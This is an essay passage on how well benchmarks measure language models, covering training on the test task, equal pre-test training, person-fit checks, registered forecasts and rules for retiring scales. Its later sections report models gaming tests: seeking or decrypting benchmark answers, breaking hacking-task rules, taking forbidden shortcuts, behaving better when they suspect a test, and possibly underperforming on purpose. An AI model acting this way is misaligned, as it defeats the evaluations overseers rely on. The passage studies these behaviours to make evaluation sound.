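Published experiments have mostly tested the second kind of prediction, that irrelevant changes don't affect scores, and have often found that it fails. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) studied what happens when developers use their knowledge of the tests during training, for example by adding question-and-answer data. They don't regard this as cheating, because the training data doesn't include the test questions, but it may raise scores without improving the attribute the test is meant to measure.

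They took 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters and compared those trained before November 2023 with later ones. The statistical model was

A = α max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

where A is accuracy, C is the compute used in training, c is the point at which scores begin to rise above chance, and r is the score expected from guessing. N is 1 for the newer models and 0 for the older ones, so θ is the newer models' advantage at equal compute. It was 7 points on MMLU and 19 points on GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems. The team then trained every model further on the same data for each type of task. The advantage fell to half a point on both benchmarks, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

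The two groups of models compared so far differ in many ways, so a second experiment varied the task training directly. The researchers took the older models, trained copies of the larger ones on the task data and kept the originals as a control group. The copies gained 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, slightly more than the gap between the generations. Training on the task was therefore enough to produce what looked like a generation of progress. When both groups then received the full training, the difference shrank to 0.6 points.

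A third experiment changed only the format. In the usual versions of ARC and HellaSwag, a test of common sense, the evaluator calculates how probable the model finds each option as a continuation of the question and counts the most probable as its answer. The model never sees the options listed together. In this format the newer models had no significant advantage. When the researchers presented the same questions as multiple choice, listing all four options, the newer models were far ahead. A leak of the questions would probably have helped in both formats, so the advantage seems to come from skill at multiple choice.

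It is harder to say whether the extra training merely familiarises a model with a task or teaches it something. The multiple-choice training used about 100,000 questions from other benchmarks. Many were on reading comprehension and could hardly have taught the law and chemistry that MMLU tests, so familiarity is the better explanation there. The mathematics training used about 600,000 problems, which may well have made the models better at mathematics. Equal scores after training therefore don't show that the older models were equally able beforehand.

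Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, come closer to separating the two by giving the model almost no answers to learn from. They first train it on a single solved example. The model then attempts each benchmark question several times, and they reward the attempts that give the most common answer. If 10 of 16 attempts give 42, they reward those 10, whether or not 42 is correct.

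One experiment compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematical base model, with versions that various teams had trained further to reason. In direct testing, the further-trained versions led by an average of 27 points. When all the models received the same preparation before testing, the gap almost vanished. DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which was trained on the output of a much stronger model, still kept a consistent lead. This exception makes the method more credible, because a procedure that erased every difference would be useless for measurement.

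Two details weaken the result a little. The scores before preparation came from earlier papers, so part of the 27 points could reflect different testing conditions. Rewarding agreement may also improve reasoning, not just reveal it. Overfitting is less of a concern because models that Wang and Heckel prepared on half of a benchmark did almost as well on the other half.

### The same preparation for every model

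These findings suggest giving every model the same training for a benchmark before testing it. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) did this in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* with 61 models from six families and 24 benchmarks, which produced 1,464 further-trained models. They say this measures a model's "potential."

Kendall's τ measures how well two benchmarks agree in ranking models. It is the share of pairs of models they put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Across pairs of benchmarks, τ averaged 0.52 in direct testing and 0.76 after preparation, which means that, ignoring ties, two benchmarks agreed on average on 76% of pairs of models before and 88% after. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. The first principal component explained 70% of the variance in scores before preparation and 86% after. Among Qwen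 models alone, it explained 93% after preparation.

Base models ranked in a similar order before this training, which suggests that the training did not impose the order. Zhang and colleagues ranked the untrained models by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, using documents from 2025 that none of the models could have seen. For base models, these rankings agreed with the later benchmark rankings at an average τ of 0.78. For models that developers had already trained to follow instructions, the average was 0.51.

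The models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and differences that large are easy to detect once preparation is equal. Agreement could be much lower among the best current models, which differ less. The researchers also excluded six benchmarks with odd results during training, such as more than a fifth of the models failing to improve. The first component rises with training compute, so it has the same ambiguity as any other general factor.

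Equal preparation is an attractive way to do without a population of models. A prepared score depends on the model, the test and the training recipe, and the recipe is a convention that anyone can write down and that new model releases don't change. But the choice of recipe matters a great deal. Wang and Heckel found that accuracy on a mathematics benchmark varied by more than 16 points depending on which data set they used for ordinary further training. With their own method, accuracy varied by less than 1 point when they changed the single example.

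The approach also requires permission to train the model, which some commercial developers don't readily give, and training data, which many newer benchmarks lack. It measures a model's potential, which matters to a firm that plans to adapt the model to its own work but doesn't answer the tax company's question. A firm that will use a model without adapting it should test it in that form.

### Rankings without measurement

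Hardt concludes more generally that benchmarks were never good at measuring and didn't have to be. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an article for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, he calls rankings "the primary scientific export" of benchmarks. His best evidence is ImageNot, an image recognition data set that researchers built to be as different as possible from the standard ImageNet while matching its size. When they trained the important models of the period on ImageNot from scratch, the models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

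Hardt doesn't claim that the argument fully applies to language models. The ImageNet models were all trained on the same data, whereas developers of language models choose their own, so a worse model may score higher because it was trained more on material like the test. His remedy is to give every model the same preparation before comparing them. According to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), he thinks benchmarks are fundamentally broken but can be fixed.

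He also points out that, even with equal preparation, adding weak models can change the order at the top of a leaderboard that combines many tasks into one ranking. Suppose a leaderboard counts how many rivals each model beats on each of three benchmarks. A beats B on the first two, and B beats A on the third, so A leads by 2 wins to 1. Then the leaderboard adds two specialised models that come last on the first two benchmarks but land between B and A on the third. A now has 3 + 3 + 0 = 6 wins and B has 2 + 2 + 3 = 7, so B leads, although neither model has changed. A ranking combined in this way depends on the population of models as much as any scale does.

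Sühr and colleagues accept Hardt's argument when models are trained on the same data, but they cite work in which scores on a test and on a changed version of it were unrelated or inversely related. They also warn that a comparison between a model and a group of people on one task may not hold on another. The two positions are similar, and Florian Dorner is an author of both the Sühr paper and the paper on training on the test task.

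They go too far, though, in calling specific accuracy figures "essentially meaningless" because small random fluctuations sway them. When researchers rebuilt the ImageNet test set, accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points, according to Koyejo in *Compass and certificate*. Random fluctuation would have raised some models' scores and lowered others', and could hardly have lowered them all by so much. The new images were harder, so the two test sets were not random samples from one population. When tasks are sampled at random from a defined set, accuracy on the sample estimates accuracy on the whole set, and the standard error measures how precise that estimate is.

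Koyejo separates three properties of a benchmark, each of which can hold or fail independently: the order of the models, the level of their scores, and the construct the scores are meant to measure. Developers who want to know whether a change improved their model can often rely on order alone, and a mistake wastes some training time. A regulator deciding whether to allow a medical system needs to know the level, and a mistake harms patients. If five models solve 52%, 55%, 58%, 60% and 61% of a representative sample of cases, even a perfect ranking would not show that the best model fails on about two cases in five.

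## What would a framework need in order to hold for future models?

A thermometer made in 1990 works on a patient born in 2020, even though its manufacturer had no sample of future patients. If a test of reasoning could work the same way, its designers wouldn't need to know which language models will exist in 2030.

### Thermometers and their limits

Early temperature readings depended on an arbitrary choice of liquid, much as measurements of language models can depend on an arbitrary choice of population. Physicists removed this dependence without needing a representative sample of hot objects. If a mercury thermometer and an alcohol thermometer both read 0 in melting ice and 100 in boiling water, the alcohol one reads only about 44 when the mercury one reads 50. In the 1840s the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault looked for a type of thermometer that would at least give consistent readings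 from one instrument to another. Mercury thermometers made of different kinds of glass gave different readings at high temperatures, while air thermometers filled to different pressures gave nearly the same ones. In 1848 William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, proposed defining temperature by the work that an ideal heat engine can do, which does not depend on any particular substance.

Stenner had this history in mind when he credited the thermometer's success to good theory about the instrument. On his view, tests of language models lack a theory of why some items are harder than others. With such a theory, a new model could be measured like any other object.

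Using a thermometer also requires assumptions about the object. A thermometer shows its own temperature, which equals the object's original temperature only if the two reach equilibrium and the thermometer barely changes the object. A large thermometer in a drop of water breaks the second condition. The first fails a few hundred kilometres above the Earth, where the gas is hotter than 500°C but extremely thin. A thermometer in the shade there would radiate heat away faster than the gas could supply it, and would read far below zero. Sühr and colleagues give a more obvious example, a heart rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may well show a number, but the robot has no heart rate to measure.

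In measurement theory, the mathematical study of when numbers can represent an attribute, Duncan Luce and John Tukey proved in 1964 that a scale with equal intervals can follow from order alone, provided that the order meets certain conditions. For models and tasks, one condition is that if one task is easier than another for one model, it is easier for every model. Their proof assumes no distribution of ability, so the scale needs no random sample of models. But the conditions must hold for every model in the set, and if 200 language models meet them, the theorem does not guarantee that they will still hold when a 201st is added.

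The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Thermometry shows that a measurement can be valid without a sample of the objects it applies to. Physicists can describe the class of suitable objects by its properties and check whether a new object has them, however rare such objects are. Validity without a fixed population is therefore possible in principle, but no theory yet predicts from a language model's architecture or training whether a given reasoning test will work on it. Until one does, evaluators have to check each new model.

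### Object, tasks and unit

A score needs a description of the system that produced it, including the model's version, prompt, tools and reasoning limit. A second laboratory can test the description by trying to reproduce the score from it alone. With the variances in the earlier tax example, two single runs of the same system on the same 400 questions should differ by less than about 3 points 95% of the time. If the second laboratory's score differs by 9 points, the description probably leaves out something important.

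The tasks need a definition that does not mention models. They could be defined as "questions that customers sent us in 2026", but not as "questions that the best models fail", because the meaning of that phrase changes with every release. Two teams that have seen no results can test a definition by each drawing 400 tasks from it and running the same system on both sets. If the system solves about 80% of the tasks, the two scores should differ by less than about 5.5 percentage points in 95% of such tests. The rebuilt ImageNet test set would have failed this test by a wide margin.

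Real use is a good source of test tasks, but these tasks can change with the models too. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI paper, replays recent user conversations, with identifying details removed, to an unreleased model. This makes the test much more realistic, but users had those conversations with an earlier model and may well ask a better one for harder things.

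The unit of measurement should stay the same when models enter or leave the pool. Evaluators can check this by adding or removing some models, recalculating, and seeing whether the other models' scores change. Success rates on a fixed set of tasks pass this test, and so do time horizons in human minutes. The Epoch index fails, though its scores usually change by only a few points. Passing doesn't make a unit meaningful, since the number of letters in a model's name would also pass.

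### Does the scale fit a new model?

Psychometricians use person-fit statistics to check whether a scale suits an individual test-taker. Suppose two new models attempt five tasks whose difficulties researchers estimated from older models.

| Difficulty | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | solved | solved | solved | failed | failed |
| Model B | failed | failed | solved | solved | solved |

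In Rasch's model, the ability estimate depends only on how many of the tasks a model solved, so both models get an estimate of 0.59. But among test-takers who fit the scale and solve exactly three of these tasks, 56% should solve the three easiest, and only about one in 720 should solve the three hardest. These figures are the same at every level of ability, as in Rasch's comparison of two items.

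A common person-fit statistic, Zh, starts with the log-likelihood, the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities of what happened on each task. It then compares this sum with what the scale predicts for someone of that ability:

Zh = (log-likelihood − expected log-likelihood) / standard deviation

The expected log-likelihood here is −2.53, with a standard deviation of 1.11. Model A has a log-likelihood of −1.43, so its Zh is +1.0. Model B has −7.43, so its Zh is −4.4. Values below −1.96 usually count as anomalous. Five tasks are too few for this cutoff to be accurate, but the calculation is the same for 500. The single ability of 0.59 is a reasonable summary of model A but is misleading for model B.

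*Measuring Competency, Not Performance* (2025) calculated Zh for language models on medical benchmarks, topic by topic. Strong models were mostly within the normal range, while models with abilities below −1 had anomalous patterns much more often. Weak models probably guess more, and a lucky guess is as likely on a hard question as on an easy one. A model that solves nearly everything has few failures that could fall on unexpectedly easy questions, so the normal results for strong models are limited evidence that the scale fits them. The study also estimated question difficulties from the same models that it checked, so it did not test whether the scale fits new ones.

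Answers can also be too regular. *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026) used another statistic, infit, which should be about 1 and falls when a record is less random than the scale predicts. On questions about mobile-device skills, infit was below 0.70 for 53% of model-generated records and 37% of human ones. Because this cutoff flags more than a third of the people, it is not a very useful warning sign, at least on a scale of seven questions.

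Like tests of invariance, person-fit checks can't detect a change that affects all tasks equally, but it is still worth requiring a good fit before reporting a score. Evaluators could include tasks well below a new model's expected level, where unexpected failures would be easy to see. If the model's answers don't fit the expected pattern, evaluators could report its success rates without placing it on the scale.

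### Leaks and training for the test

Model B's pattern could arise if the answers to the three hardest tasks had leaked into its training data. A model with internet access can also look for answers during the test. According to *Where We Are on Evaluation Awareness*, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to find the answers to BrowseComp, a web research benchmark, and to decrypt the benchmark's evaluation data instead of solving the problems.

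The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, gives models hacking tasks with rules about what they may attack. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it checked broke those rules or tried to in some runs, for example by searching online for solutions or probing the test software. When asked afterwards, the models described this as wrong less than half the time. AISI reviews transcripts by hand and knows of no undetected cheating in its published results, but it says cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

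The rate of attempts showed no clear relationship with capability. AISI thinks the rate depends largely on how developers trained each model. A correction that worked for one generation could therefore be wrong for the next, even if the two were equally capable.

New tasks that nobody outside the testing organisation has seen can reveal a leak. Suppose a model solves 80% of 400 published tasks and 65% of 400 new ones from the same source. The standard error of the difference is about 3 points, so a 15-point gap is very unlikely to be due to chance.

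To detect training aimed at a benchmark, evaluators have to change the format of the tasks, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did with ARC and HellaSwag. New tasks in the same format are not enough, because a model that has practised multiple-choice questions will do well on new ones too.

### Recognising the test

A model may also respond differently because it suspects it is being tested. In one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being tested in 96% of runs, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) compares the problem to psychology experiments, in which people may behave differently if they know about the test conditions.

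A model can consider the possibility that it is being tested without acting on it. Anthropic has tried to measure whether its models act on this awareness by examining their internal states in simulated conversations. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites the company's finding that awareness of a test shaped a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, and in between 32% and 36% for three other recent Claude models. cheema objects that Anthropic does not report how much the behaviour changed, or in which direction.

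Cheema calls for "evaluation invariance", meaning that a model behaves the same whether or not it believes it is being tested. This closely resembles measurement invariance, with suspected tests and apparent real use as the two groups.

Experiments show that recognising a test can change a model's behaviour in large and hard-to-predict ways. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a speaker describes editing a model's written reasoning. Removing its remarks about a test increased covert misbehaviour and inserting such remarks reduced it, so a test that this model recognised would make it look better behaved than it is.

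*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it what the evaluation was for changed its success rate substantially, and correct and incorrect stated purposes had opposite effects. A model's guess about the purpose of a test may therefore matter more than whether it recognises the test.

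The effect can also change from one version of a model to the next. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a sentence to a task saying that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The share of runs in which Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut fell from 34% to 7%, while for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, it fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, since it took a couple of days and the comparison used a single task. If the result holds up, a detail that evaluators could safely have ignored for one model greatly changed the behaviour of its successor. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports a similarly rapid change among Chinese models, which within months went from almost never recognising tests to recognising them nearly as often as US models.

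Most of this evidence is about conduct rather than ability. A model that is already doing its best on a mathematics problem won't necessarily do better because it recognises the benchmark. But it could do worse on purpose, and person-fit would not reveal this if the model failed only the hardest tasks. Evaluators would need to compare its test results with its work in real use.

### Forecasts on record

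Researchers can usually make their framework fit a new model's results once they have seen them. Truong and colleagues therefore call for registered forecasts, which researchers record in advance and later score against the models' actual results.

Truong and colleagues distinguish several levels of prediction and consider the easiest, filling in missing answers for known models and known items, largely solved. On AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark with 4,985 items, about 31 well-chosen items were enough to estimate ability with a reliability of 0.95.

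Predicting the difficulty of an item that nobody has tried is harder. For reading questions from school tests, predictions based on features of the text correlated at 0.77 with difficulties estimated from pupils' answers. Nobody has shown that such predictions work for long, open-ended tasks.

The hardest part is predicting how an unseen test-taker will answer. Truong and colleagues cite evidence from language models that imitate students, and the results vary greatly. The properties of synthetic reading tests built this way correlated at 0.93 with those of tests made by experts. When models imitated programming students, the correlation between the students' real and simulated abilities was only about 0.36. Neither result shows that anyone can predict how future language models will answer.

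A second set of levels deals with change over time. Researchers can reconstruct how ability changed if they have enough past results, but AI developers rarely test successive versions in a way that allows this. Forecasting the next change and separating real change from the effects of testing are both harder. Truong and colleagues say that no existing method credibly predicts how an unreleased model will do on a benchmark that does not exist yet. They add that almost nobody records such predictions, so researchers can't find out which methods work.

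A forecast of a future model's score depends on the scale and on a guess about the pace of progress. To test only the scale, researchers can record the item difficulties and the formula before the model comes out. They then estimate the model's ability from its answers to a random half of the tasks, and use the recorded difficulties to predict its answers to the other half. ADeLe's tests on new benchmarks came close to this, but its predictors had already been trained on thousands of the same model's answers.

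Suppose the second half has 100 tasks, and the recorded method gives 50 of them a 90% chance of success and the other 50 a 30% chance. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0, and lower is better. If the model solves 45 of the first group and 15 of the second, the recorded method scores 0.15, while forecasting 60% for every task would score 0.24. If the model instead solves 30 of each group, the recorded method scores 0.33, which is worse than the uniform forecast's 0.24, but forecasts of the total alone would not reveal this because the total is still 60, as predicted.

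Accurate forecasts for 20 models from one cohort would still be limited evidence, because developers copy one another's methods. Forecasts have to stay accurate when developers change how they train their models.

### One semester ahead

*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tests predictions across such a change, though only in retrospect. The study groups models into half-year periods by release date and counts an item as saturated if the three most capable models from the previous period all solved it. It then tests whether transcripts of a new model's correct solutions to saturated items alone can predict its ability on the remaining, harder items. The number of correct answers provides no information here, so any prediction has to be based on how the model reached them.

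In the best method, a language model compares pairs of transcripts. For 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026, this method had a mean squared error of 0.26, compared with 1.37 for a baseline. The square roots of these figures give typical errors of about 0.5 and 1.2 units of ability. The baseline is easy to beat because it allows for no progress, predicting that every new model will have the average ability of the previous period's models. A forecast that continued the recent trend would have been harder to beat.

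The method's errors did not grow as new models surpassed the strongest earlier model by larger margins. But it did no better than the baseline in four of the ten earlier and later periods tested for mathematics and science. The largest failure came in early 2025, with the first reasoning models. In mathematics, the mean squared error was 6.20 for five reasoning models and 0.24 for three other models from the same period.

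The predictions for the reasoning models were 2.1 to 3.0 units too low. With a discrimination of 1, a model predicted to have a 50% chance of success on a task would really have had an 89% to 95% chance. Hiding the reasoning text reduced the error only to 3.37, so the judges had not simply misread the longer transcripts.

These results suggest that a method can handle stronger models but still fail on models that work differently. The test may also have been too easy, because the researchers held each item's difficulty fixed across periods when calculating the abilities that the method had to predict. If difficulties had drifted, those abilities would also have been wrong.

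### When to retire a scale

A scale's makers should say in advance when they will stop applying it to new models. The most familiar reason to stop is saturation, and the saturation study cites earlier research that found signs of it in nearly half of 60 widely used benchmarks. A retirement rule can refer to the best current models without making the scale's unit depend on them. For example, the makers could retire a test once three models from different developers solve more than 95% of newly drawn tasks.

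A framework also needs a rule for how much misfit should retire the scale. If the scale fits, about 2.5% of models should have a Zh below −1.96 by chance. Among 20 independent new models, three or more would fall below that value only about 1% of the time, so three would be a reasonable threshold. Close relatives should count as one model. Otherwise, several variants of one unusual base model could be enough to retire the scale.

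The last trigger is that a scale's registered forecasts do worse than a simple rival's for two cohorts in a row, at which point the makers could stop using it. Waiting for the second cohort reduces the risk of abandoning a good scale after one unlucky result, but it could leave a bad one in use for another half-year. A regulator who relies on the scale to approve medical systems might prefer to stop after the first failure.

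Retiring a scale would not invalidate comparisons between the older models it fit. Evaluators should keep some unpublished tasks and those models' answers to individual items so they can later check what changed. Until a replacement scale is ready, they can report new models' success rates on a defined set of tasks.
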